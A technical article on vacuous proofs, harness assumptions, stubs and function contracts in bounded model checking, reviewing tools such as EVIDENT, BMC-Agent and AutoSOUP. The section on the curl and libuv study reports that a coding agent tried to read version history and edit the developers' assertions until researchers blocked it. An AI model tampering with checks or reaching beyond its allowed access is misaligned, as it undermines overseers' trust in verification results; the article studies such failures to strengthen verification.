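Suppose someone later wants to check long messages and adds `__CPROVER_assume(msg[0] > 16)` without deleting the earlier line. No byte satisfies both conditions, so A(t) is false for every execution and the formula is unsatisfiable whatever the property. CBMC would report success for the bounds checks. It would also report success for an `assert(0)` placed after the call, even though that assertion fails whenever an execution reaches it.

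A proof of this kind is *vacuous*, meaning it succeeds because there is nothing to check. Certora's *Vacuity* documentation gives an example from its smart-contract prover, a rule that requires x > y and y > x and then asserts false. By default, the prover marks the rule as verified.

The idea predates these tools. *Bounded Loops* (2026) credits Beer and colleagues (2001) with identifying formulas that pass only because their "if" part is never true, and Kupferman and Vardi (2003) with a more general definition that covers any formula with a part that has no effect on the outcome. It also observes that the commands and test suites used to accept a coding agent's work usually have no such automatic check.

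Contradictions in practice are harder to spot than x > y and y > x, because each condition can look sensible alone. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports one from a project in which language models translate mathematics into a formal language. One hypothesis of a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals was that the list of zeros was complete, and another concerned their order. The statement had been judged faithful when translated back into ordinary mathematics, but a later review of the proof found that the two hypotheses could not both be true. People make these mistakes too. Kolyakov and colleagues found 11 harnesses with wrong or contradictory input constraints, including one that verified even though its assumption excluded every input.

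### What makes an assumption justified

An assumption is *justified* if every caller establishes it before the call. It is *convenient* if its author added it to remove a counterexample and nobody has examined the callers. Both look the same in the harness. Sun and colleagues point out that the model checker can't tell them apart either, because its query doesn't include the callers.

To *discharge* the assumption, an engineer has to prove it at each call site, where it becomes an assertion:

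```c
void on_message(const uint8_t *msg, size_t n)
{
    uint8_t out[16];
    if (n == 0 || msg[0] > 16 || n <= msg[0])
        return;
    assert(msg[0] <= 16);    /* decode's assumption, now a property */
    decode(msg, n, out);
}
```

The harness for `on_message` leaves the message bytes unrestricted. The assertion holds because the function has already rejected values above 16. Without the `msg[0] > 16` test, the checker would report a message starting with 17 as a counterexample, exposing the hidden overflow. One proof now shows that `decode` is safe whenever its assumption holds, and the other shows that `on_message` always satisfies that assumption. Function contracts automate this process. The checker assumes a function's precondition when it checks that function and asserts the precondition when it checks a caller.

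An input assumption in the harness has to be proved for every caller, including those that call through function pointers. A caller's harness may also make its own assumptions, which then have to be proved for that caller's callers.

Sun and colleagues describe how their agents do this for `read_u32`, a helper from an AI-written operating system that reads four bytes without checking the buffer's length. An agent first proposes the precondition that the pointer is not null. The solver returns a counterexample in which a valid pointer leads to fewer than four bytes. No call in the project can pass such a pointer, so the agent strengthens the precondition to require four readable bytes. In the example, the two packet-parsing functions that call the helper satisfy this precondition because they check the lengths first.

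But `read_u32` is also a public function, and the proof about internal callers doesn't cover a program outside the project that passes it a two-byte buffer. Sun and colleagues repeatedly see public helpers in model-written code that omit their own checks, while the existing callers happen to supply safe values. Whether the missing check is a defect depends on what the interface guarantees to its users.

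The paper also sets four conditions for adding a clause to a contract to remove a counterexample. The clause must exclude that counterexample, some input must still satisfy the contract, the clause may not exclude any other counterexample unless that one has also been shown to be spurious, and no observed caller may violate the clause. The tool enforces most of these. It places `assert(0)` after the assumptions to check whether any input still satisfies them, and it asserts the new clause at the observed call sites. It cannot enforce the condition about other counterexamples, because the solver never lists all of them. In a run on 600 functions, the tool went through 611 rounds of refinement and rejected 95 proposed clauses that would otherwise have gone into the contracts.

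### Input that an attacker controls

The chain of callers ends where data enters the program from a network, a file or another process, so no caller can establish the assumption there. An attacker can put any value in the first byte, even if a protocol document limits payloads to 16 bytes. Only a check in the program itself can guarantee `msg[0] <= 16`, so assuming it in the harness amounts to assuming that the program has a check that `decode` lacks.

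If the operating system fills the buffer and reports its size, the harness can still assume that `msg` points to `n` readable bytes. But it should let every byte the sender chooses take any value its type allows.

### EVIDENT: a plausible range that hides a kernel bug

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes EVIDENT, a system built around this rule. Static analysers produce many false alarms on large programs such as the Linux kernel, and several recent tools use a language model to choose which warnings to discard. Discarding a warning implies that no execution can trigger the error, which a model's explanation can't establish. In EVIDENT, the language model only writes a harness for the code around the warning. Frama-C/Eva, a sound static analyser for C, then determines whether the error can occur. Eva's result depends on the harness,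 as CBMC's does.

The paper's main example comes from an Android audio driver. Simplified, the code is:

```c
int items[16];
long v = control->value[0];      /* chosen by the user */
if (v > 16) return -EINVAL;
int n = v;                       /* 64 bits cut down to 32 */
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = control->value[i];
```

The loop can run past the end of the array despite the test, because `v` is a signed 64-bit number and every negative number passes. For example, the value −(2³² − 17) becomes 17 when the program truncates it to 32 bits, and the loop then writes to `items[16]`, one element past the end. An earlier model-based filter and a manual review had both dismissed this warning, although the vendor had already patched the bug.

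A model that writes a harness can make the same mistake in code. It could infer that the value normally lies between 0 and 16 and write `Frama_C_interval(0, 16)`. Eva would then prove, correctly, that no write in the harness leaves the array. The proof would not rule out the overflow in the driver, because the interval excludes the negative values that trigger it. This repeats the `msg[0] <= 16` assumption, but looks even more reasonable because the driver contains a test against 16.

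EVIDENT therefore doesn't let the model choose ranges. For each numeric input, the model writes `abstract_value(x)`, which stands for every value that the C type of `x` allows. EVIDENT also rejects harness code that clears or copies whole objects, since that could silently fix fields at zero. The model still decides where on the reported call path to start, which objects to build and how to connect them. Starting later on the path skips the checks in earlier functions, which only adds inputs, so it can leave a false alarm in place but can't hide a bug.

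Three checks then look for mistakes in the harness. Li and colleagues illustrate each with an error that a model really made.

- **Input range.** One harness gave an index its full range, then returned early if the index was too large, before it called the driver. EVIDENT compares the possible values just after initialisation with those just before the driver code starts, and any loss fails the check. It can miss restrictions that link several inputs to each other.
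- **Sink reachability.** The *sink* is the operation named in the warning. One harness built a structure with the wrong layout, so Eva hit an invalid access and stopped before the sink. There was no alarm at the sink because Eva never analysed it. The check requires that Eva reach the sink, though not on every path.
- **Path reachability.** One harness left a callback empty, and the driver took a fallback route that skipped part of the reported data flow but still reached the sink. The check fails if Eva can't reach an intermediate point but can reach a later one. It does not show that a single execution passes through all the points in order.

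If a check fails, the model gets the result and tries again. EVIDENT discards a warning only when all the checks pass and Eva rules out the error. Otherwise, it keeps the warning for a person to inspect.

#### Results on 200 warnings

The test set contained 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers from two existing detectors, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. The researchers ran each method three times per warning and took the majority result. With GPT-5.5 as the language model, the methods compared as follows:

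| Method | False alarms discarded (of 160) | Real bugs discarded (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, a general coding agent | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 |
| BugLens, an earlier model-based filter | 127 | 14 |
| EVIDENT, model chooses ranges, no harness checks | 116 | 9 |
| EVIDENT, full ranges, no harness checks | 99 | 1 |
| EVIDENT, complete | 102 | 0 |
| EVIDENT, but the model makes the final decision | 98 | 4 |

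The difference between 9 hidden bugs and 1 is the most useful number here. Eight of the nine were hidden because the model chose too narrow a range, although the analyser was sound throughout. The same narrow ranges discarded more false alarms, so anyone who judged the harnesses by how many warnings they cleared would have preferred the unsafe version. In the last row, the model overruled correct analysis results in four cases, three of them because it reasoned wrongly about C integers.

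The complete system also discarded no real bugs with three other models, though weaker models left more warnings unresolved. With GPT-5.4 mini, it discarded 78 false alarms and left 47 warnings without a verdict. Its accuracy with GPT-5.5 was 71.0%, below the 73.0% to 76.5% of the methods that let a model decide. Accuracy is a poor measure for this task because it counts a missed kernel bug the same as a few minutes of unnecessary review.

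Of the 58 false alarms that remained with GPT-5.5, nine involved restrictions that real callers impose and the harness left out. Proving those restrictions at the call sites would safely remove some of these alarms. Most of the others came from simplified versions of called functions or from limits on Eva's precision.

Missing none of the 40 bugs is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if the bugs were independent, the true miss rate could be about 7%. They probably aren't independent, since 39 came from one detector and two groups of drivers. The team also developed the checks on the same 200 warnings, using a different language model, and finalized them before the evaluation. Li and colleagues don't claim that the checks catch every bad harness, and they exclude the case of a model that deliberately evades them.

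### Reachability checks

EVIDENT has a warning that identifies a location and a data flow, but most harnesses have no such warning. The simplest general safeguard is to put `assert(false)` after the assumptions and check that it fails. If it passes, no execution reaches it.

CBMC automates this with `--cover assume`, which tests a false assertion before and after each assumption. In the CProver manual's example, which assumes x > 0 and then x < 0, the result is "SATISFIED" before the second assumption and "FAILED" after it, so the second assumption removed the last remaining inputs. Certora's prover checks for vacuous rules with the option `--rule_sanity basic`.

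Kani automatically marks unreachable checks, but only for five kinds: assertions, arithmetic overflow, negation overflow, array indexing and division by zero. Its manual warns that Kani may report other checks as "SUCCESS" when they hold vacuously. For anything else, an engineer can write `kani::cover!(condition)`. Kani's design document *Cover statement* says this becomes two assertions, which test whether any execution reaches the line and whether the condition can be true there.

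Deductive tools can check for proofs that never use their goal. Dafny (2023) added the flag `--warn-contradictory-assumptions`, which warns when the verifier completes a proof without using the goal. *Beyond LLM Judge* applies a similar check to theorems by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and testing whether the proof still goes through.

All these methods detect an empty set of inputs, but not one that is merely too small. With the single assumption `msg[0] <= 16`, executions still reach every line of `decode`, and `assert(false)` after the call fails as it should. An engineer can expose the problem by checking whether a particular value is allowed, for example by adding `assert(msg[0] != 17)` before the call. If that assertion passes, the harness excludes 17. But the engineer has to think of 17 first, and one who does is already close to finding the bug.

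### Coverage of the harness

A proof's line coverage is the share of the code's lines that at least one permitted execution reaches. Kolyakov and colleagues measured it under each harness's own assumptions, models and loop settings. Low coverage is a good reason to look for an assumption that is too strong.

For `decode`, coverage hints at the problem only in the repaired function, not in the original, which has the defect. In the repaired function, the assumption `msg[0] <= 16` prevents any execution from reaching `return -1`, so the report shows that line as uncovered and someone may ask why. Coverage of the original function is 100% even though it lacks the check on `msg[0]`, because coverage only measures lines that exist.

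Another kind of coverage records what a proof used. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* applies it to Dafny. If a proof doesn't depend on its goal, the goal was proved vacuously. If it doesn't depend on an assumption, the assumption was unnecessary. If it doesn't depend on a statement in the program, either the specification leaves that statement unconstrained or no execution reaches it. This method would show that the proof of the original `decode` depends on `msg[0] <= 16`. Somebody would then have to discharge that assumption, though the dependency doesn't show that it is wrong. In the repaired version, the assumption would be unnecessary and the engineer could delete it.

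The results are only as exact as the solver's list of the facts used in the proof. *ProofPulse* (2026), a coverage tool for Dafny, found that the solver Z3 can list facts the proof didn't need, so the tool has an option to remove them one at a time. In one of its examples, a contradictory precondition alone was enough to prove that 2 equals 3.

### Deliberately injected bugs

*Mutation* is a direct test of the harness. An engineer or a tool puts a bug into the code and runs the check again. If the check still succeeds, the harness or the property may be too weak to catch that bug.

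Deleting the length test from the repaired `decode` introduces an overflow. CBMC finds it with the unrestricted harness but still reports success with the harness that assumes `msg[0] <= 16`, which exposes the bad assumption. If the length test stays but the loop condition changes from `i < len` to `i <= len`, a 16-byte payload causes a write to `out[16]`, and CBMC catches it with both harnesses. A bad harness can therefore score well if inputs it allows can trigger most of the injected bugs.

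The choice of mutations matters for this reason. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) uses faulty versions of correct programs to find specifications that accept too much. It first creates up to five mutants per task through mechanical changes, such as replacing plus with minus or "and" with "or". If those are not enough, a language model adds subtler faults, such as wrong boundary handling. For a harness, the most informative mutation is usually to delete a validation check, because a missing check is the bug an unjustified assumption would hide.

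Some surviving mutants are harmless. Changing `i < len` to `i != len` in `decode` has no effect because `i` starts at 0 and rises by one, so no harness could detect the change. Someone has to identify these cases by hand.

### Replay on a known bug

Replay uses a real bug instead of an invented one. The check should fail on the revision before the fix and succeed on the revision after it. A harness that succeeds on both would have missed the bug.

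*Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) did this on a larger scale for component-level harnesses, using 89 recreated memory-safety defects. The harnesses exposed 66 without changes and 8 more after changes such as larger loop bounds. They missed the other 15. In 10 of those cases the checker ran out of memory, so it did not falsely report the code as verified. The study also found 19 new defects.

A harness can expose a known bug that an added assumption then hides, so an evaluation needs a rule for whether that bug counts as found. *AutoSOUP* (2026), a system that generates such harnesses, infers preconditions that suppress some reported errors. Its evaluation counts a vulnerability suppressed this way as exposed only if the precondition can be violated where the component is called. This rule is sensible because a precondition that callers can violate points to a bug.

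A harness that catches one old bug may still miss a different one. Newly generated code also has no history of fixed bugs to replay, so mutation is often the only option.

### An agent that builds harnesses for curl and libuv

Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim (2026), in *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering*, used replay to test harnesses written by a coding agent. They chose three historical bugs in which an assertion already in the source code could fail. Two were in the data-transfer program curl and involved malformed DNS responses and HTTP headers with empty names. The third was in the libuv library, where an off-by-one assertion rejected the highest valid Unicode character. The agent, running GPT-6 Luna, received the name of the function and had to build everything else.

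A *soundness guard* checks each simplified version of a called function. The agent starts with a version that may return anything and narrows it step by step. For each restriction the agent adds, the checker searches for an input that makes the real function violate it. In the paper's example, a function should always return a number from 0 to 10, but overflow makes it return −10 for the smallest 16-bit input. A simplified version that left out this case would hide a real assertion failure. The agent's fourth attempt included the case, and CBMC found the failure.

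A *precision guard* runs the real code with the values from each counterexample, which prevented 11 false reports in the case study. The system also rejects a successful result if no execution reaches the end of the harness.

CBMC found all three bugs in the old revisions. On the fixed revisions, it proved the libuv function safe and returned "unknown" for both curl functions. For curl, the replay shows that the harnesses can find the bugs but does not prove that the fixes work. The agent built separate harnesses for the old and new revisions. When the researchers tried reusing a harness across revisions, two of the three worked unchanged and one needed a more exact stand-in for a called function.

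The researchers also ran three other verifiers on the harnesses. All three found the libuv bug. KLEE, which explores program paths with symbolic inputs, also found both curl bugs after the researchers added some missing definitions by hand. CPAchecker and Ultimate Automizer found neither, largely because they didn't support parts of curl's code. Using a second verifier helps guard against faults in the first, but not against a bad assumption in the harness, because both verifiers use the same harness.

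The input assumptions are the weak point of this design. The paper describes a harness that gives inputs arbitrary values, but the prompt also lets the agent make assumptions about what real callers guarantee and instructs it to keep inputs small enough for the loop bound. The soundness guard tests only the stand-ins for called functions, so both kinds of restriction depend on the agent's judgement. That judgement was not always good, as the agent tried to read the project's version history and edit the developers' assertions, and the researchers had to block both. With three bugs and one checker, the study shows that the approach is feasible but gives little evidence of how often it would fail.

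### What HarnessLLM counts as success

Wang, Liu and Huang (2026) describe *HarnessLLM*, a tool that turns existing Rust tests into Kani harnesses. It produced 294 harnesses for nine libraries. They report a 100% success rate, counting a harness as a success if Kani can compile it within ten attempts. By the same measure, Kani's own generator, Autoharness, had a 41% success rate, mainly because it can't construct many user-defined types.

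This is real progress on a tedious task, but it doesn't show that the harnesses are adequate, since a harness with two contradictory assumptions also compiles. The paper reports that the extracted code still called the same functions as the original test in about 95% of cases. That comparison uses the constants from the test, so it can't reveal which inputs the finished harness excludes. The tool also removes the tests' assertions, so the harnesses check only for memory errors and crashes.

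The language model also limits input length. In the paper's example, a test passes a ten-byte array to a text-decoding function in `pdf-rs`, a library for PDF files. The generated harness allows only lengths below ten, so it excludes even the input it was derived from. It still found a real bug, in which the function reads the second byte of a pair when only one byte is left. The researchers ran that check with unwinding assertions switched off, so a successful result could have missed bugs in loop iterations beyond the checker's limit.

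The harnesses exposed six bugs, all in `pdf-rs`, and its developers have fixed five. These bugs are better evidence of the harnesses' quality than the compilation rate, although they come from only one of the nine libraries. The evaluation did not use mutation testing or replay known bugs. The five fixes would now make replay possible, since each provides a faulty and a corrected version of the same function.

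## Models that stand in for missing functions and the operating system

Even with a harness that allows every input, a check can miss a bug when the code calls another function. The checker needs a body for that function, but sometimes the real source code is missing, as with a vendor's library or a hardware device. In other cases, checking the real body takes too much computation, because the checker copies its loops into the formula at every call.

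Suppose that `decode` gets the length from a helper:

```c
uint8_t read_length(const uint8_t *msg) { return msg[0]; }

int decode(const uint8_t *msg, size_t n, uint8_t *out)
{
    uint8_t len = read_length(msg);
    for (size_t i = 0; i < len; i++)
        out[i] = msg[i + 1];
    return len;
}
```

This version behaves exactly like the original, including the overflow. We assume that `read_length` belongs to a library that came without source code, since there would otherwise be no reason to replace a one-line function.

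### Three kinds of replacement

A *stub* is a replacement body written for the check. The crudest kind returns any value of the right type, which takes one uninitialised variable in CBMC:

```c
uint8_t read_length(const uint8_t *msg)
{
    uint8_t r;               /* any value from 0 to 255 */
    return r;
}
```

The solver can choose 17 for `r`, so it still finds the overflow. This stub covers every value the library could return, but not side effects. If the real function also wrote to a buffer, the stub would leave that buffer unchanged, and the check could miss a bug that depends on the new contents.

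An engineer can also write a narrower stub by hand, based on the documentation. If the protocol limits payloads to 16 bytes, the engineer might add `__CPROVER_assume(r <= 16);` before the `return`.

The third choice is a function contract that the checker has proved against the function's real body. Proving it takes more work and requires the source code.

### False alarms and hidden defects

With the hand-written stub, the formula for the defective `decode` becomes

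len = r ∧ **r ≤ 16** ∧ [ (0 < len ∧ 0 ≥ 16) ∨ … ∨ (16 < len ∧ 16 ≥ 16) ∨ … ∨ (254 < len ∧ 254 ≥ 16) ]

No values satisfy it, so CBMC reports success. An assumption about `msg[0]` produced the same contradiction in the harness, but it is harder to notice here. A probe placed before the call, `assert(msg[0] != 17)`, fails, which correctly shows that the harness allows a message starting with 17. The check still misses the overflow because nothing connects `r` to the message. In the solver's executions, `read_length` can return 5 or 12 for a message that starts with 17, but never 17. A useful probe has to test the returned value, for example with `assert(len != 17)` after the call to `read_length`.

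Suppose instead that the real library function returns 16 whenever the first byte is larger than 16. `decode` is then safe, but the stub that returns any value produces a false alarm, a counterexample with a length of 17 that can never occur. The narrower stub would correctly remove it. The line `r <= 16` is therefore correct for this version of the library but hides a memory error with the other. A check of `decode` alone gives the same verdict in both cases.

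A stub can hide a bug by leaving out a single return value. *AutoSOUP* gives an example in which a loop over a ten-element array uses `<=` where it should use `<`, and another function supplies the limit. The overflow stays hidden if the stub for that function returns only values below 10, and appears once the stub can also return 10.

A stand-in can even remove the property being checked. Wang and colleagues ran into this with six programs from SV-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools. The programs report a violation by calling `reach_error()`, which they define as `abort()`. A bounded model checker treats `abort()` as the normal end of an execution, so a violation ended the execution without making the check fail. All six programs passed, and they also passed with their properties negated. The researchers then replaced the body of `reach_error()` with an assertion.

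#### An allocator that never fails

Another variant of `decode` could avoid the overflow by creating its own buffer:

```c
uint8_t *out = malloc(len);
for (size_t i = 0; i < len; i++)
    out[i] = msg[i + 1];
```

The buffer is now always long enough, but `malloc` returns a null pointer when memory runs out, and the first write goes to an invalid address. If the model of `malloc` always returns a valid block, the formula includes no execution in which that pointer is null, so the check succeeds. A coverage report doesn't reveal the bug either, because the code has no branch for a failed allocation.

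Wang and colleagues' contract for a memory allocator in FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices, allows allocation to fail. After a successful call, a counter of used bytes must have grown by exactly the requested size, and the returned pointer must mark the start of the new block. After a failed call, the pointer must be null and the counter unchanged.

That contract doesn't specify when a call may fail, so its stub can fail the first request even when no memory has been used. A harness for testing what happens when memory runs out therefore had to assume that the first allocation succeeds. A looser contract, which guaranteed only that the counter grows, raised false alarms because the checker could no longer prove that two blocks don't overlap.

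### Assume-guarantee reasoning

When the source code is available, an engineer can check the stand-in against the real function. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* does this by splitting one large proof into smaller ones linked by contracts. For example, a contract for `read_length` might require one readable byte at `msg`, guarantee a result of at most 16 and list no memory that the function may change.

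The checker first tests the function against its contract, a step that Wang and colleagues call *Enforce*. It assumes the precondition, runs the real body on arbitrary inputs and asserts the postcondition. For the version of `read_length` that returns `msg[0]`, the assertion fails on a message that starts with 17, so the false guarantee is never used in the proof of `decode`. The engineer must use a weaker guarantee, such as "the result equals `msg[0]`", which passes.

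In the second step, *Replace*, the checker removes the function's body at each call. It asserts the precondition there, gives an arbitrary value to everything the function may change, and assumes the postcondition. The formula for `decode` again contains `len = msg[0]`, and the solver finds the overflow.

The logic is short. Let *f* be the function, *s* the state before the call, *P* the precondition, *Q* the postcondition and *R* the property that the caller needs. Then

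**P(s) ∧ Q(s, f(s)) ∧ (∀s′. Q(s, s′) ⇒ R(s′)) ⇒ R(f(s))**

Enforce establishes Q(s, f(s)), which means the contract permits the real outcome f(s). Replace establishes *R* for every outcome s′ that the contract permits, so *R* holds for f(s). Wang and colleagues proved this and related statements in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Their model treats a function as an abstract mapping between states and leaves out loops, the encoding of C into formulas and C's memory. The proofs cover the method, but the code that implements it in ESBMC remains unverified.

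A contract also needs a correct list of what the function may change, because the caller's check assumes that everything else keeps its value. CBMC tests every write against this list. ESBMC compares the values of global variables before and after the call, which produces fewer conditions for the solver when a function writes often. In a synthetic test with 500 writes, ESBMC generated 5 conditions and CBMC generated 521, but ESBMC ran only about six times faster.

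However, ESBMC's method doesn't track dynamically allocated memory or global pointers, so a function that appends a node to a linked list could pass without declaring the change. A caller's proof could then rely on the list's outdated contents.

### What a contract checked up to a bound guarantees

The main result in Wang and colleagues is *relative soundness*. If Enforce succeeds at an unwinding bound *b*, then the check with contracts finds every violation at *b* that a check of the whole program, with all the function bodies in place, would find. Replacing bodies with contracts can add false alarms, since a contract may permit results that the real function never produces. As worded, the proposition covers only caller properties about memory that the callee is not allowed to change, but the theorem behind it has no such restriction.

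The proposition compares one bounded check with another, so both can miss the same bug. Suppose `read_length` adds up a list of bytes that ends with a zero, counting each byte as at most 8. The total is at most 16 after two iterations, but a third can bring it to 24. If Enforce follows the loop for two iterations and silently drops longer executions, it accepts the guarantee "at most 16". A whole-program check with the same limit would drop the same executions, so the proposition holds even though both checks miss the overflow.

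The contract makes the gap harder to see. Once Replace has removed the helper's loop, the formula for `decode` has no unwinding assertion for that loop. The assertions for the remaining loop all pass, so the result looks complete. A reader therefore has to look up the bound and the unwinding assertions for every contract the proof uses. If those assertions all passed during Enforce, the contract holds for executions of any length that satisfy its precondition, and callers can rely on it.

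The researchers also tested the implementation on one correct example and five altered versions. Checking with contracts caught both faults that the whole-program check found. It also caught a write to an undeclared global variable, which the whole-program check had no property to detect, and it raised a false alarm after they weakened a postcondition. The results agree with the theory, but five alterations to one small function are only a limited test of the tool.

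### The ML-KEM case study

ML-KEM is a standard method for two parties to agree on a secret key, designed to resist quantum computers. The C library mlkem-native implements it and already includes contracts written for CBMC, which makes it a fairer test than code written for the experiment. Wang and colleagues checked a function that brings the coefficients of a polynomial into the range from 0 up to a fixed modulus. Its contract guarantees that every coefficient ends up in that range. A second function calls it two, three or four times, depending on the security level. With four calls, the times in seconds were:

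| Coefficients | ESBMC, full bodies | CBMC, full bodies | ESBMC, contracts | CBMC, contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 182.0 | 44.6 | 6.3 | 14.4 |
| 128 | 495.4 | 147.7 | 20.6 | 58.3 |
| 256 (real size) | over 600 | 599.7 | 104.8 | 239.9 |

The paper's abstract counts CBMC as not finishing at the real size, but the detailed results show that it finished 0.3 seconds before the ten-minute limit. The more useful comparison is between each tool's own times with contracts and with full function bodies. Each tool finished well within the limit with contracts but had little or no time left with the full bodies. Comparing ESBMC with CBMC is less reliable, because switching ESBMC to another solver cut its Replace step from 24.8 seconds to 1.5.

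Contracts help when a function is slow to check and the program calls it often. But for a function that only adds two polynomials, with 16 coefficients and four calls, contracts raised the checking time from 0.68 to 1.78 seconds.

The ML-KEM proof is also limited in scope. It shows that the coefficients stay in range, but not that they are correct. The researchers replaced constant-time helper functions, which defend against timing attacks, with an ordinary branch. The library's own proofs use loop contracts and hold without a bound, so the experiment mainly shows how well the method scales.

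In the same library, 68 of the 197 contracts have no postcondition. These contracts are enough to prove memory safety inside the function, but they don't constrain its result. When Replace uses one of them, it allows any result, as the crudest stub does, so a property that depends on the result can't be proved.

### BMC-Agent: contracts from language models

Most code has no contracts. Sun and colleagues' BMC-Agent has language models propose them and uses CBMC, ESBMC or Kani to check them. An agent drafts each contract from the function's body and some of its callers, because an agent that looked only at the body could mistake a bug for intended behaviour. The system starts with the functions that others depend on, so an agent drafting a caller's contract can use the contracts already written.

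A fixed rule keeps the real bodies of small, simple callees. An agent reads the other bodies and keeps those that a contract would describe too loosely, such as a short function that returns a stored value. Stubs built from contracts replace the rest.

Loose stubs produce many false counterexamples, so the system tests each one in four stages:

1. It puts the real callee bodies back, fixes the inputs to the values in the counterexample and runs the checker again.
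2. It asks the solver whether each caller could supply those values, moving up the call graph one call at a time.
3. An agent writes a program that follows the whole chain of calls, and the system compiles and runs it to see whether the fault occurs.
4. An agent judges whether the situation is realistic, for example whether the hardware could ever be in that state.

If a counterexample fails, an agent can propose a tighter contract, subject to the tests described earlier.

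These four stages deal only with reported violations. When a stub is too narrow, the solver returns no counterexample, so there is nothing to examine. Checking each function separately against its contract protects against defects hidden in this way. According to Sun and colleagues, a result carries over to the real program only if every call satisfies the callee's precondition, the callee satisfies its contract on all executions its callers allow, and the stub covers every effect of the real body.

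#### Active and latent bugs

An *active* bug is one that the program's existing callers can trigger. A *latent* bug needs a call that the project doesn't contain yet, such as a call to a public function from another program. If `on_message`, which rejects lengths above 16, is the only caller of `decode`, the overflow in `decode` is latent. It becomes active if a programmer adds a caller without that check.

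Whether a latent bug matters depends on the *threat model*, a description of what an attacker can control. On a finished device that can't load other programs, an attacker can only send messages, and `on_message` stops the bad ones. With a library, the attacker may control the arguments that an outside program passes to `decode`.

BMC-Agent normally turns a latent bug into a precondition, as it did for `read_u32`, so the preconditions on public functions are a good place to look for such bugs.

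#### Results on generated and mature code

VibeOS, the AI-written operating system that `read_u32` comes from, has about 15,000 lines. On 600 of its functions, the checker produced 3,670 counterexamples, which BMC-Agent merged into 785 groups. BMC-Agent passed 161 cases to the final realism check and reported 43. Manual review confirmed 21 of these as bugs. An earlier system, FM-Agent, which relies on a language model's reasoning instead of a solver, reported 120 problems, of which 20 were confirmed. The two systems found mostly different bugs. FM-Agent found six violations of documented behaviour, a kind of bug that BMC-Agent did not find, including a sound driver that reported success after a failed transfer. Sun and colleagues estimate a cost of about 15 cents per function.

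Much of BMC-Agent's ability to find bugs depends on the components around its solver. On 47 functions containing 11 of the known bugs, it found 7 without the replay stage, 1 without the realism check, and 2 with fixed settings in place of the configuration agent.

On 29 Linux driver programs with a known error, CBMC alone found the error in 10, and BMC-Agent, using the same CBMC engine, found it in 18. On a smaller library that CBMC could check as a whole, the two scored the same. The gain came from breaking up programs that were too large for one formula.

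The strongest evidence is that Linux maintainers had merged 14 of the research team's 42 proposed fixes by November 23, 2026. Most of these fixes are to code that runs after an operation fails. One driver, for example, turned off a clock even though the device had failed to suspend. A stub that always reports success, like the allocator that never fails, would make such code unreachable.

The team's own review also confirmed 68 defects in eleven other projects, including seven in Claude's C Compiler, a largely AI-generated program, and 32 in the bootloader U-Boot. Many functions passed in the widely used libraries OpenSSL and libxml2. These passes are useful evidence about code that had already undergone years of random testing, but each result holds only up to the loop bound and under a contract that an agent proposed.

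### Angelic assumptions

Checking every counterexample takes work, and without the source code nobody can compare a stub with the real function. *Angelic verification* reduces false alarms by asking an easier question. An ordinary verifier is *demonic*, meaning that missing code may do whatever causes a failure. In Das, Lahiri and colleagues, in *Angelic Verification*, the verifier instead looks for an acceptable assumption φ about the missing code that makes the program *P* correct:

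**∃ φ ∈ Φ : φ ⊨ P**

Φ is the set of assumptions that the user considers acceptable. The verifier shows a warning only if it finds no suitable φ.

Assuming that the unknown `read_length` returns at most 16 is enough to prove the defective `decode` safe. If Φ includes simple limits like this, the verifier suppresses the warning. This avoids a false alarm if the library caps the length, but misses a real bug if the library returns `msg[0]`.

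Das and colleagues limit this risk by rejecting assumptions that are too strong. Suppose a function tests whether a pointer is null, handles both cases and then uses the pointer anyway. Assuming that the pointer is never null would remove the error but would also make one branch unreachable, so the verifier reports a warning. The user can also add known facts. For example, if a length of 17 appears in a log, the user can mark `assert(len != 17)` as a statement that no assumption may prove. Assuming that `len` is at most 16 would prove it, so the verifier must reject that assumption.

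Static Driver Verifier checks whether Windows drivers use the operating system's functions correctly. Lahiri, Lal and colleagues (2020) explain in *Angelic Checking within Static Driver Verifier* that the tool was hard to extend to new classes of drivers that had no harness and stubs. Parts of the angelic verifier now ship with the tool, according to Microsoft's *Angelic Verification* project page.

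In *Memory-Safety Verification of Open Programs With Angelic Assumptions*, Takhar and Bijlani (2025) draw the acceptable assumptions from common programming habits. Their system, Seeker, uses a language model to collect typical patterns from code that handles buffers, then adapts them to the program under check. It reports a program as correct only if a proof succeeds under these trusted patterns. On the paper's benchmarks, Seeker identified 79% of the false alarms and missed no real bugs. This result depends on the missing code following the patterns. If a library function breaks a common habit, the assumption about it would be wrong, and a bug is likely there. Angelic verification is therefore useful for deciding which warnings to read first, but it provides only weak grounds for calling code verified.

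### How AutoSOUP derives its models

*AutoSOUP* starts with loose models and tightens them only when the checker reports a violation. It works on components of embedded operating systems and first includes the source file that contains the function being checked. For each function outside that file, a language model writes a stub based on the return type. A stub that returns a number can return any value, and a stub that returns a pointer always returns one to a valid object. The pointer rule keeps the formula small, but the stub for a project's own allocator then never fails, so the check can miss a caller that doesn't test for a null pointer.

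The system can then replace stubs with real code by adding more files, as long as the check stays within its time and memory limits. If the checker can't reach some code because a stub has no side effects, the model extends the stub to write arbitrary values through its pointer arguments.

When CBMC reports a violation, the model proposes an assumption that would remove it. The system accepts the assumption only if the harness still covers the same code, then checks the assumption against the callers and the real versions of the replaced functions. If the assumption always holds, it stays in the harness. If a real path breaks the assumption without causing the error, the assumption was too strong and the model weakens it. If a real path breaks the assumption and causes the error, the system reports a bug.

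The assumptions strongly affect the verdict. On average, 413 of 580 checks passed with the loose models, and 532 of 539 passed after this last stage. A language model decides whether the paths satisfy each assumption, so this step is weaker than Enforce, where a solver proves the contract. The list of callers can also be incomplete when a program calls functions through pointers.

The evaluation recreated 60 known vulnerabilities in three embedded operating systems. It compared the system with Codex, a general coding agent that received the goal but no detailed method, and with Seeker:

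| Method | Vulnerabilities exposed (of 60) | Missed because of a wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| *AutoSOUP*, one source file | 40 | 2 |
| *AutoSOUP*, adjacent files included | 39 | 0 |
| Codex | 17 | 14 |
| Seeker | 25 | not known |

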